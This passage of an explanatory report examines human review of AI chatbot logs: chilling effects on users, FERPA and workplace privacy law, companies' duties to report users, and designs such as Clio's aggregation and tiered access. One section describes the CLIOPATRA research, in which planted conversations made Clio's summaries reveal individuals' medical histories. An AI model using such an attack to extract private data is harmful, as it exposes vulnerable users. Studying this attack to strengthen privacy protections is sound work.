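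Such users' openness doesn't mean they would accept human review. Some may confide less once they learn that the law does not protect them as they thought, and they could learn this suddenly from a news report about an arrest.

In a second study, *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 354 American adults how various privacy controls would affect their willingness to confide in a new chatbot. Being able to delete conversations or the whole account helped most. Processing data on the user's own device helped less, and participants found it hard to understand. An extra login check made them less willing because it would get in the way when they were upset, although they recognised that it protected them.

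The preference for deletion suggests that people worry about a lasting record, but many doubted that the controls would work as promised. None of the nine controls let users refuse human review, so the results can't show how much human review matters to users. Both studies also recruited only people who already used chatbots for support at least monthly, so they would have missed anyone whom monitoring had already discouraged.

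Some users don't think about privacy until something reminds them. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, observed ten computer science students as they wrote emails and summarised documents in a simulated version of ChatGPT. In the first session, the students concentrated on the tasks and showed little concern for the personal details in the material. In the second, a panel highlighted details such as names and addresses before the students sent a message, and let the students remove them, make them vaguer or replace them with false ones. The students then protected more of the information.

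Ten students are a very small sample, and practice may explain some of the change because the panel always came in the second session. But the study describes a form of caution that barely limits users, since a student who removes a social security number from a prompt can still get help with the email.

### When the question is a request for help

The most serious loss occurs when someone in danger decides not to write. OpenAI estimates, as cited by Kwesi and colleagues (2026), that more than a million ChatGPT users a week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If knowing about human review stopped 5% of a million such users from writing, that would be 50,000 people a week. The 5% is only an illustration, borrowed from the Google study. Some might talk to a friend or a doctor instead, which could be better for them, but others might tell nobody.

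Whether review does more good than harm for people in crisis depends on how useful the alerts are. Suppose a conversation with a chatbot gives a suicidal student a benefit B, and an alert that leads to help gives a further benefit A. Reviewers catch a share s of the students who write, while a share c stay silent because of the review. Review then helps on balance as long as

c < sA / (sA + B)

If reviewers catch 60% of cases and an alert is worth as much as the conversation, review does more good than harm as long as fewer than about 37% of the students stay silent. If an alert is worth only a tenth as much, perhaps because the school has no counsellor to respond, the limit is about 6%. If the usual response is a frightening visit from the police, the value of an alert (A) may be negative, so review does harm even if nobody stays silent. The formula leaves out the harm from false alerts.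 It also assumes that the chatbot conversation helps, but the value of the conversation (B) could be negative too if the chatbot handles suicidal users badly.

A student whose parents would reject them for being gay has more to fear from an alert than one with supportive parents, and so may be more likely to stay silent. But telling students about review could also encourage some to ask for help, as the Highline student did by writing messages for staff to read.

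Some of the caution that review causes is desirable, and counting it as a harm would exaggerate the drawbacks of review. An employee who decides not to paste a client's contract into a chatbot has avoided misuse. Someone who asks how to support a sister without mentioning her diagnosis has protected the sister's privacy and can still get advice.

Defenders of review can also point out that many users forget about the log or never knew it existed. That limits the chilling effect and deterrence equally. Users can suddenly remember the log when a classmate has to see the principal about a message or a newspaper reports an arrest. An organisation that relies on forgetfulness to avoid chilling effects may face them when its review becomes visible.

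### How to test it directly

None of the experiments described above told a random group of users that people might read their chats. An AI company could test this by showing a random half of its users a notice that trained staff may read conversations its software flags, and showing the other half only the usual terms of service. Software could count how many people in each group asked about subjects such as depression, sexuality or legal rights, without anyone reading the chats. The company could also survey both groups to find out whether those who asked less had moved to another chatbot.

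Detecting a drop in rare questions would require a very large test. Each week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one-tenth in that share, OpenAI would need about a million users in each group. ChatGPT has enough users to run this test in a week, but a school district would have to study more common questions.

Companies could also study their own past records, as Penney did with Wikipedia's. In February 2026, many users learned about human review at the same time, from reports that OpenAI's staff had read the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats. A company could check whether users then asked fewer questions about sensitive but lawful subjects, and whether the number later recovered. Outside researchers could study Wikipedia and Google because both published usage figures, but they would need AI companies to release similar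 counts for chatbot conversations.

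## What privacy law lets reviewers see, keep and pass on

How careful a user needs to be depends partly on who can legally receive a flagged conversation. American schools have some of the most detailed rules on this, under the student-records law FERPA. In a hypothetical case, a 15-year-old at a public school tells a chatbot on his school laptop that the boys who beat him up will "pay for it on Friday". Monitoring software flags the message, a moderator at the vendor reads it, and an assistant principal receives a screenshot with the student's name.

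### Whether the chat is an education record

FERPA protects the chat only if it is an education record. Such a record must relate directly to a student and be maintained by the school or a party acting for it, according to the regulations reproduced on the U.S. Department of Education's *FERPA* page. The screenshot meets both conditions because it names the student and the vendor stores it for the school.

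It is less certain whether the law covers the rest of the student's log. In a 2002 case against the Owasso school district, the Supreme Court decided that pupils who mark each other's work do not "maintain" the grades. *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (Cole, 2021) explains that the Court associated the word with a filing cabinet in a records room or "a permanent secure database". A log that the vendor keeps for a year under the student's name fits that description fairly well, but a message that software scans and immediately discards probably doesn't. The U.S. Department of Education reads the law broadly, and in 2025 it told schools that the records parents may inspect include all information directly related to a student, apart from certain statutory exceptions.

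FERPA doesn't cover every copy of a chat. If the student used a private ChatGPT account, FERPA doesn't cover OpenAI's copy, because OpenAI keeps it for its own purposes. It does cover a screenshot the vendor takes for the school. A teacher's private notes are also exempt as long as nobody except a substitute teacher can see them. FERPA also doesn't stop a teacher from reporting a threat overheard in a corridor. A threat typed into a chatbot usually reaches the school as a record, so FERPA protects it more than the same words spoken aloud.

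### How the vendor comes to read it

A school normally needs a parent's written consent before it discloses an education record. FERPA's exception for "school officials", which can include contractors, lets the vendor's moderator read the chat without that consent. The contractor must do work that staff would otherwise do, use the records only for the purpose for which it received them, and be under the school's direct control in how it uses and keeps them. The school's annual notice to parents must also explain who counts as a school official and what gives them a legitimate reason to see a record.

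A contract can establish direct control, and sometimes the vendor's standard terms of service are enough, according to Education Department guidance that Cole cites. Nobody from the school has to supervise the moderators. Schools must keep a list of most disclosures, but they don't have to list disclosures to school officials, so parents may be unable to find out from the file how many moderators read the chat.

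The vendor can't sell the chat with the student's name attached. It may release a version with all identifying information removed, but deleting the name might not be enough. Under the regulations, the chat is still identifying if a reasonable person in the school community could tell who the student is, and many of his schoolmates may know about the fight.

### What parents can see and challenge

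The student's parents can ask to inspect the screenshot, and the school must show it to them within 45 days. The school must also explain the record if they reasonably ask, and it can't destroy the record while a request is outstanding. If the chat mentions the other boys, the parents may see only the information about their own son. These rights pass to the student when he turns 18 or enters college.

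Parents who think the record is inaccurate or misleading, or that it violates their child's privacy, can ask the school to change it. If the school refuses, they can demand a hearing. A school employee with no direct interest in the outcome may run the hearing. Parents who lose can add a statement, which the school must keep with the disputed record and disclose along with it. This gives families a formal way to challenge a label such as "threat of violence" on a joke, even where the vendor offers no appeal. But the hearing concerns what the file contains, so it can't undo a call to the police.

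Parents have to know a record exists before they can ask for it. *Statement of Cody Venzke* (Venzke, 2025), an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) lawyer's testimony to Congress, points out that FERPA doesn't require schools to tell parents about anything in their child's file unless they ask. Venzke also describes parents who were sent from one office to another when they tried to see data held by education technology companies.

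FERPA's rights belong to parents, so the law gives little protection to a student who is hiding something from them. If software flags a 15-year-old's chat about being transgender, the parents can inspect that record too. The Education Department has made such access a priority. *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (Cole and Donley, 2026) reports several investigations of states and school districts. In early 2026 the department found California's education department out of compliance over policies that shield information about students' gender identity from parents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Parental Rights and Student Gender Transitions at School*. Even if a school promises not to volunteer what a student tells a chatbot, it can't safely promise to withhold a stored chat from parents who ask for it.

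### When the school can tell the police

FERPA lets a school disclose a student's record without consent in a health or safety emergency if the school identifies an "articulable and significant threat" to the student or others. The school may then inform anyone, including the police, who needs the information to protect people. The U.S. Department of Education's 2019 question-and-answer document, *School Resource Officers, School Law Enforcement Units, and the Family Educational Rights*, explains that an official must be able to say what the threat is and why it is significant. The school must note the threat and who received the information in the student's record.

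The invented message mentions identifiable victims and a day, and the student has a recent motive, so the school could easily justify calling the police. It could probably justify calling over a much vaguer message too, because the department will not overrule a decision that had a rational basis at the time. But the exception covers only the emergency, and the 2019 answers rule out a blanket release, so the school would struggle to justify handing over a year of the student's chats about other subjects.

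FERPA does not require a school to call the police. Any such duty comes from state laws like Tennessee's. A vendor that contacts the police directly must be acting for the school, and its disclosure must fit one of FERPA's exceptions.

Without an emergency, the police generally need consent, a court order or a subpoena to get student records. The school must usually try to notify the parents before it complies with an order or subpoena, so that they can object, but a court or the agency that issued the subpoena can order secrecy in some law enforcement cases. Guidance from the ACLU (2025) raises concerns that Immigration and Customs Enforcement's requests for student records conflict with schools' duties under FERPA. A student's immigration status isn't a health or safety emergency, so a school that found it in a flagged chat could not use the emergency exception to pass it on.

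### What changes if school police keep the record

Many schools have a law enforcement unit, which can be a police department, a security office or one person. The U.S. Department of Education's *What is a “law enforcement unit”?* mentions that some schools give the role to a vice principal. Records that the unit creates for a law enforcement purpose and keeps itself are not education records under FERPA, which neither requires nor forbids their release and gives parents no right to inspect them.

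The screenshot remains an education record protected by FERPA after a school forwards it to its police officer. An officer who receives it as a school official can't give it to the city police unless an exception applies. But the officer's own report of an interview with the student is exempt from FERPA if the school's law enforcement unit keeps it.

| Copy | Education record? | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
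| Screenshot in the vendor's system | Yes | Parents on request, school officials with a legitimate reason, others with consent or under an exception |
| The same screenshot, forwarded to the school's police officer | Yes | The same people |
| The officer's own investigation report, kept by the unit | No | Depends on school policy and state law |
| The officer's report, copied into the principal's files | Yes, for the principal's copy | The same people as for the screenshot |
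| OpenAI's copy of a chat on a private account | No | Depends on OpenAI's policies and other laws |

The regulations don't settle whether parents can see the alerts if the law enforcement unit runs the monitoring software itself. The unit could argue that it creates every alert for a law enforcement purpose, so parents have no right to see them. The parents could answer that the unit also uses the alerts for counselling and discipline, and that the student, not the unit, created the chat.

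### Why FERPA limits monitoring so little

Every rule in the example applies after someone has made a record. FERPA regulates access and disclosure much more than collection, so a school can fully comply while scanning every chat, if it keeps the results secure and shows them to parents on request. FERPA also sets no general deadline for deleting chats. It does not cover most private schools below college level, because they take no money from the Education Department.

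The Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that individuals can't sue under FERPA. They can complain to the Education Department, which can withhold federal money from a school that refuses to comply. A House bill would let parents and adult students sue and would give the department 90 days to resolve complaints, according to the Office of Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's *Congresswoman Harriet Hageman Introduces Bill to Strengthen Parental Oversight and Educational Transparency* (2025). Congress Docket's *Parental Rights Relief Act* (2025) lists no action on the bill after it was referred to a committee on the day it was introduced.

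The last significant amendment to the regulations was in 2011, according to Clarke (2026), which notes that AI learning platforms now record details such as how long a student hesitates before answering. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, shows the same definition of an education record in August 2026. On 3 December 2026 the Education Department withdrew 118 guidance documents that it called "outdated, inconsistent or unnecessary" (Knott, 2026, *ED Rescinds “Outdated” Guidance Docs*). Withdrawing guidance doesn't change the regulations, but a school that relies on the 2019 answers about police should check that those answers still apply.

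The Senate HELP Committee's *Learning Innovation and Family Empowerment (LIFE) with AI Act* proposes clearer notice and consent for parents when schools adopt AI tools. In the meantime, voluntary agreements fill some of the gap. In November 2026 Anthropic entered one on student privacy with teachers' unions. Randi Weingarten, who leads one of the unions, hopes its safeguards will one day be "embedded in law" (Modan, 2026, *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*).

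### Other laws that require or restrict school monitoring

The Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) requires schools that accept certain federal subsidies for internet access to have a safety policy that includes monitoring what minors do online. Districts often cite this requirement to justify their monitoring software, as Lawrence has done in court. But CIPA also states that it does not require anyone to track the internet use of an identifiable minor or adult. A district may have good reasons to buy software that sends alerts naming individual students, but CIPA doesn't require it. CIPA's filtering rule covers obscene and harmful images, so it doesn't require schools to scan the text of chats either.

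The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) limits what companies do with data from children under 13, so it wouldn't help the 15-year-old in the example. The Federal Trade Commission amended its COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. They may no longer keep a child's data indefinitely, and they need separate parental consent to share it with third parties unless the sharing is integral to the service. The commission has long allowed schools to consent on parents' behalf for educational purposes. It considered adding this to the rule but didn't, because the Education Department was planning its own changes to FERPA.

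Public schools must also follow the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. In *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a school to search a student's bag without a warrant if it had reasonable grounds to suspect wrongdoing and the search was not excessively intrusive. Schools that scan every student's chats do so without suspecting any particular student. They can cite later cases in which the Court allowed drug tests of athletes and other students without individual suspicion, or argue that students can't expect privacy on a school's laptop. Students can answer that chat logs may reveal much more than a drug test does, including their health, religion and family problems. The Lawrence lawsuit may let a court decide between these arguments.

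Venzke says FERPA doesn't override stricter state laws. A 2022 Minnesota law generally prohibits schools and vendors from monitoring what students do on school-issued devices. One exception covers imminent threats to life or safety, and a school that uses it must normally tell the student or a parent within 72 hours what it looked at and why. Another covers whatever a school must do to receive the federal internet subsidy, so a school might still justify routine monitoring by citing CIPA. California requires districts that collect students' social media activity to notify families, collect only what concerns safety, and delete it within a year of the student leaving or turning 18.

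By December 2025 nearly two dozen states had issued guidance on AI in schools, mainly on subjects other than chat log review, such as academic integrity, bias and how to buy AI tools. Only Ohio and Tennessee required schools to write an AI policy, according to Venzke.

### What employers may read

American employers can read most of what staff type into a company chatbot. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts eavesdropping and access to stored messages, but it has exceptions for consent and for whoever provides the system. An employee who accepts a policy that says the company monitors its tools has usually given that consent. New York, Connecticut and Delaware have laws that require employers to give notice of electronic monitoring, but these laws don't require them to show that they need to read the chats or that a narrower check would fail.

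Two attempts to strengthen protections for workers failed in 2025. In February, the acting general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board withdrew a 2022 memo that had urged the board to presume that some intrusive monitoring was illegal because it could discourage employees from organising. In October, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers.

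European law requires monitoring to be proportionate. The leading case, *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, concerned an engineer whose employer had asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions. In 2007 the company recorded about a week of his messages, including intimate ones to his fiancée, and dismissed him for private use of its equipment. He knew the company banned private use, but not that it would read his messages. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6 that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy.

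Under the judgment, national courts should consider whether the employer gave notice beforehand, how much it read, how many people saw the results, whether it had a legitimate reason, whether something less intrusive would have worked, and what happened to the employee. An employer needs a stronger reason to read the content of messages than to record that somebody sent them. A bank that searches prompts for customers' account numbers could probably justify doing so under these criteria. An employer that sent every AI conversation to a reviewer, as Microsoft's software allows, would find it much harder, even if every employee had signed a notice.

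Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), employers can rarely rely on consent to monitor employees, because someone who depends on the job isn't free to refuse. They usually have to show that their interest in monitoring outweighs the employee's privacy. In December 2024 the French regulator fined a property company €40,000 over practices that included measuring employees' inactivity and taking regular screenshots. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned software that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets this ban as covering software that uses biometric data, such as faces and voices, but not software that looks for anger or distress in the text of a chat.

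### The Hamburg ruling

In Germany, an employer also needs the agreement of its works council, the elected body that represents staff, before it introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. Courts apply this rule even if the employer does not intend to monitor anyone, so a company chatbot whose logs managers can open needs the council's agreement even if nobody plans to read the logs.

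In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts. According to *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues, 2025), the court reasoned that the employer was not monitoring staff as long as it didn't know which employees used ChatGPT, when, how or how much. OpenAI had a log of the conversations, but the employer couldn't see it.

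The ruling makes sense as a definition of monitoring, but a rule meant to protect employees from surveillance can also encourage unmonitored use. A company that buys a chatbot with proper security and an audit log has to negotiate with its works council and justify any review under the GDPR. It can avoid that negotiation by telling staff to use their own accounts instead. Managers then can't see employees' chats, but clients' data may end up in consumer accounts.

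The incentive is limited because a lower court made this decision in urgent proceedings and relied on the employer's inability to see the accounts. The GDPR still makes a company responsible for customers' personal data that employees handle as part of their work, wherever they paste it. A careful company would therefore have reason to provide its own tool despite the extra negotiation.

Employers could instead ask staff to disclose when they use AI, without reading their chats. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of disclosure at a large consulting firm. Two analysts wrote pitches for fictitious clients and then revised them with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned managers to two rooms and told only one room how each pitch had been made. Disclosure gave managers more information, but they undervalued the analysts' contribution when ChatGPT had helped. Employees who expect that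 reaction have a reason to hide their use of AI, so employers may find a disclosure rule hard to enforce without checking chat logs.

### When AI companies may report a user

The Stored Communications Act, part of the same 1986 law, restricts when American communications companies can reveal what their customers write. An emergency exception lets a provider give a conversation to a government agency if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The exception doesn't require providers to report anything, and it still applies if a provider's good-faith belief turns out to be wrong.

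It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it for services that carry messages between people or that store or process data for customers. A ChatGPT user isn't writing to another person, so OpenAI could argue that it is the recipient of the message, and the Act lets a recipient consent to disclosure. OpenAI could also count as a data-processing service, but the Act protects content held by such a service only if the provider has no authority to access it for other purposes. Many chatbot companies' terms allow them to use conversations for training or safety review, which could count as such authority.

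If the Act applies, a company needs an emergency or another exception before it can voluntarily give a chat to the police. Otherwise, the main limits are the company's own privacy policy and any applicable state or foreign privacy laws. Either way, OpenAI could have reported the Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025 if it had believed in good faith that there was an emergency. The Act's exception for message content has not required an "immediate" danger since Congress removed that word in 2002. OpenAI itself set the requirement that a risk be "credible and imminent", which O'Leary calls "our threshold".

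The emergency exception for content covers only American agencies. This may be one reason OpenAI sent the Brazilian farmer's messages to the FBI first.

### When they must report

American providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know about it. Since 2024 they have also had to report child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors. The largest providers face fines of up to $850,000 for a first deliberate failure to report and $1 million for later ones. Providers must preserve the reported material for a year, but the law doesn't require them to search for such material. This gives companies an incentive not to search, because they take on more duties if they scan everything. OpenAI's six-figure report count shows that at least one company searches anyway.

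Federal law imposes no comparable duty when a user threatens to kill someone. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line. From July 2027, operators must also report yearly to a state office how often they made these referrals, without identifying users. Another California law requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or loss of control over one, but not an individual user's threats. Neither law would have required a company to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

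Canada's federal privacy law permits a company to disclose personal information when an emergency threatens someone's life, health or security. The company must then tell the person whose information it disclosed, in writing. Another provision lets the company report a suspected crime to the authorities on its own initiative. Neither provision requires a report, and O'Leary's promises to the Canadian government were also voluntary.

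The EU has a broader duty that Canada could copy. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities. The duty applies to crimes that are "likely to take place", so it doesn't depend on a date or a finished plan. Its drafters had services such as social networks in mind, and it is debatable whether a private chatbot conversation counts as hosted content.

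### Chat logs as evidence in other people's lawsuits

Courts can also demand stored chats for reasons unrelated to safety. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper wanted to examine ChatGPT's answers to ordinary users to find out how often they reproduced its articles.

In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, but it now had to keep them, including those users had deleted because they were sensitive. Individual users asked to join the case to defend their privacy, but Wang refused. The duty to preserve new chats ended that September, though OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved under the order.

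The newspapers then sought a sample of conversations. They first wanted 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million but later proposed to search that sample and hand over only the relevant chats. It argued that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The judges relied partly on the removal of those details and on a court order restricting who could see the chats. They also considered the sample small compared with the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI stores.

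These safeguards reduce the risk to any one user, but long conversations are difficult to anonymise. Someone who describes a rare illness, an employer and a divorce may be recognisable without a name. The lawyers reading the sample were looking for copied articles, so most users probably had little to fear from them. But another litigant might want one particular person's chats, such as a spouse's in a custody dispute, and removing the name would defeat the purpose of the request.

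The preservation order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or business customers whose agreements prevented OpenAI from storing their data. An employee who had switched to a personal account to avoid the company's reviewers therefore lost an exemption that colleagues on the company's account still had.

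## Ways to review logs that expose less, and what they cost in detection

Many organisations can legally read far more than they need, so they largely choose how much reviewers see. An organisation can show reviewers only summaries covering many conversations, open a transcript only after a serious flag, delete logs early, or keep logs away from anyone who grades or disciplines the user. Each option keeps harmless conversations private but also hides some misuse. Users should have less reason to censor themselves or switch to an unmonitored tool, though hardly anyone has measured whether that happens.

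### Grouping conversations before anyone reads them

In aggregate analysis, software groups and summarises conversations, and people see only the groups. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. A language model first describes a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details. Clio then converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups descriptions with similar numbers. Another model writes a title and summary for each group. Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so analysts can move from a broad category such as writing help to narrower ones.

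Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. The minimum number of accounts matters because one person can have a hundred conversations about their own illness. A model also checks the summaries and removes groups that still reveal private information.

In a test with 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final summaries. Analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. People would need 5,000 hours to read that many at three minutes each.

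Grouping conversations can reveal misuse that no single conversation shows. Clio found many accounts requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules by itself, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation. Clio also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its flagging software, which had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The software had flagged only 31% of conversations in a group of role-plays on sensitive themes.

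Grouping conversations hides rare cases. One user's description of a planned shooting may end up in a group too small to keep, or in a large one about crime fiction. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. It would therefore probably not have led anyone to the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

Anthropic also has to remove some of Clio's privacy protections before it can ban anyone. When safety staff use Clio, it keeps small groups of conversations, skips the final privacy check and lets staff link results to accounts. A few authorised people then read the suspicious conversations. The privacy tests therefore apply to Anthropic's research and not to enforcement, where Clio mainly helps staff choose which conversations to read.

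### What followed Clio

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations without reading any of them.

The researchers chose questions for Claude to answer about every conversation. A badly worded question could produce misleading categories, and these errors were hard to catch because nobody could check the chats. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the summaries sometimes overstate harm, partly because the instructions favour groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Claude will also find a problem in every conversation if the question doesn't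 allow it to answer "none". For example, a school that asked which rule each student had broken could get an accusation against every student.

Aggregates can still help outsiders estimate the base rate, which they need to judge log review and seldom know. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002% contained requests that broke its election rules. If that share applies to the whole sample, it amounts to five conversations. Even if Claude labelled every conversation correctly, the true rate could plausibly range from 0.0006% to 0.005%.

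Researchers disagree about how well the system protects privacy. Anthropic gave testers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results, and they could not. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports a stronger attack on a local copy of Clio. The researchers planted conversations designed to make the summaries reveal what a particular person had written. Knowing only the person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of invented medical chats, and the histories they recovered were almost always correct. The attack worked on fewer chats when the dataset was larger.

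Anthropic considers attacks using planted conversations impractical because it selects conversations at random and reveals the sampling period only afterwards. If it sampled one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would have to plant about 50,000 to get 50 into the sample, and the target's own chat would probably not be in it. Annamalai and colleagues reply that wider access gives more people the motive and knowledge to try. They want formal guarantees, such as a mathematical limit on how much one person's chat can affect the results.

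Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a service with millions of users. It would be much weaker for a school that analysed every chat, because random sampling would no longer protect anyone and classmates already know a lot about each other.

### Summaries for teachers

Two classroom systems apply similar ideas to far fewer people. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents MRDash, a dashboard for instructors. After a student uses an AI tutor, a second AI system summarises the session. The instructor sees the student's name, the number of messages, the kinds of question asked, the main difficulties and possible risks, such as relying on direct answers, but can't see the chat itself.

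Six university instructors and eight students tried MRDash at a three-hour workshop, using 230 sessions from 22 students in a programming course. On a five-point scale, the instructors rated it 4.5 for usefulness and 4.67 for saving time. The students rated their comfort with what it showed at 4.25.

These are first impressions from an event where no grades were at stake. The study did not follow students in a real course, so it could not measure whether they asked more questions than they would have if instructors read transcripts. It also did not check whether the risk warnings were accurate. All six instructors agreed that the summaries were trustworthy, although some pointed out that they could not check the summaries against the chats.

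Some students thought even a summary could reveal too much. One did not want instructors to know how many questions they had asked, and MRDash partly shows this by counting messages. Another warned that using the summaries as evidence of plagiarism would make students less willing to use AI tools. The Upwork experiment gives some support to these worries, since freelancers used AI less when an employer could see only how often they relied on it.

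Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides (2026), in *From Prototype to Classroom*, went further by giving the instructor information only about the class as a whole. Their AI tutor for a quantum computing course at Old Dominion University in Virginia includes a tool that answers the instructor's questions from combined records of videos, code and chats. It never returns one person's conversation.

The tool showed that students stopped watching one lecture after about 42 minutes. The exercises covered only the material before that point, so the instructor added exercises on the rest. The tool also showed that one student watched the videos but wrote no code and hardly used the chat. It did not identify the student, so the instructor could not approach them directly.

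Only five graduate students took part, so the promise of anonymity is doubtful. An instructor who knows all five could probably guess who was falling behind. A minimum group size like Clio's would prevent this, but it could also hide the entire class's results.

Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides expect students to ask the tutor questions they would not raise in class, provided the instructor cannot see the chats. The tutor recorded students' behaviour for a semester, including 75 chat interactions, but there was no comparison group. A university could test this expectation by letting instructors read the chats in a randomly chosen half of its classes and telling all students whether their instructor can read theirs.

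### Opening a transcript only after a serious flag

Under tiered access, reviewers start with a summary or an alert and open the conversation only if it seems serious. Teachers appear to like this arrangement. In *Will It Teach as Intended?*, Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 American middle school teachers who had spent about an hour setting up classroom chatbots. The teachers wanted to know who was struggling or off task without checking every chat. They preferred summaries, with the option of opening a student's history after a flag. One said that a flag would be "our go-to", and one warned that parents might object to constant monitoring. An instructor at the MRDash workshop also asked for a way to see the details for students at risk.

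No students used the chatbots in the study by Riahi and colleagues, so it shows what teachers want rather than how well tiered access works. In the earlier example of a million conversations, reviewers would open about 1% and miss ten real cases in the rest.

An organisation could add a step in which the first reviewer sees only the flagged passage. If these reviewers made the same errors as in that example, they would pass on 572 cases for someone to read in full and dismiss 18 real ones. They might well make more errors, because a short passage can mislead, as the 13-year-old's joke in Tennessee did. Reviewers should read the surrounding conversation before they call the police, even though this exposes more of the user's writing.

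Tiered access also protects fewer people when flags are common. If each of Gaggle's alerts in Vancouver, Washington, had given staff access to the student's full history, they could have read everything written by one in ten students.

### Two students under three designs

Suppose a teacher has 150 students who each have three chatbot conversations a week. On Sunday evening, one student writes in a single chat that she plans to kill herself on Friday. Another student has the chatbot write his history essay over three evenings.

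Reading all 450 conversations at three minutes each would take the teacher 22.5 hours a week, so suppose the teacher reads a random tenth. Under tiered access, software looks only for danger and flags 90% of the chats that involve it, and a counsellor reads the flagged chats. With aggregates only, the teacher receives a weekly summary of the class. All the figures are invented.

| Design | The student planning self-harm | The student having an essay written | Who can read a harmless chat |
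|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts, no flags | 10% chance that the teacher opens her chat | 27% chance that the teacher opens at least one of his chats | The teacher, at any time |
| Tiered access | 90% chance that the counsellor sees her chat | Missed | The counsellor, after a false flag |
| Aggregates only | Missed | Not identified, but the teacher learns if many students do this | Nobody |

Only two of the designs can find the suicidal student, and full transcripts find her less often than flags do because nobody has time to read everything. A school could combine the two, but adding the teacher's random reading to flags would raise the chance of reaching her only from 90% to 91%. Every student would also have to accept that the person who grades them can read their chats.

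The table holds only if she writes the message under all three designs. If she fears a call to her parents, tiered access may not reassure her, since her chat is the kind reviewers would open. Reviewing only aggregates removes that fear, but then no person learns that she needs help, and she depends on how well the chatbot responds.

Tiered access could catch the essay too if the software also flagged schoolwork. Securly's software deflected about a fifth of conversations because they involved schoolwork. At that rate, the teacher would have to read 90 flagged chats a week, which would take four and a half hours and expose many students who were only checking an answer.

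Aggregates are more useful for this problem. If the summary shows that 40% of the class had the AI write the essay, the teacher can have students write the next one in class. The summary can't prove that a particular student cheated, but the teacher doesn't need to read a log to ask him to explain his argument. A school could therefore use aggregates for schoolwork and tiered access for danger.

### How long to keep logs, and where

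Deleting logs quickly limits how much can leak or end up in a lawsuit, unless a court orders that they be kept. It also removes the history that reviewers need to recognise danger. The Brazilian farmer wrote about his plans for roughly two months, and with a 30-day limit OpenAI's reviewers could have seen only about half of that.

Deletion can also destroy evidence that would clear someone, as the photography students in Lawrence found. A school could delete unflagged chats after a few weeks but keep flagged ones until the student has had time to appeal.

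Anthropic does not keep the conversations of some business customers, an arrangement called zero data retention. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, explains that the older safeguards for these customers checked one request at a time, so they could miss an attack spread over several requests that each looked harmless. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) adds that criminals sometimes use stolen customer accounts, which are hard to detect without monitoring for unusual behaviour.

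Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reports that Anthropic now lets business customers keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Anthropic's software looks for suspicious patterns across the stored conversations and sends the customer's security team an alert that contains no prompts or responses. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations.

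The system entered public testing in November 2026, and Pogorelec's account of it includes no detection rates. The design protects a customer's secrets from Anthropic, but the customer's employees may care more about what their employer can read. The design also relies on the customer to investigate honestly. If the customer's managers are behind the misuse, no reviewer at Anthropic can open the chats to find out.

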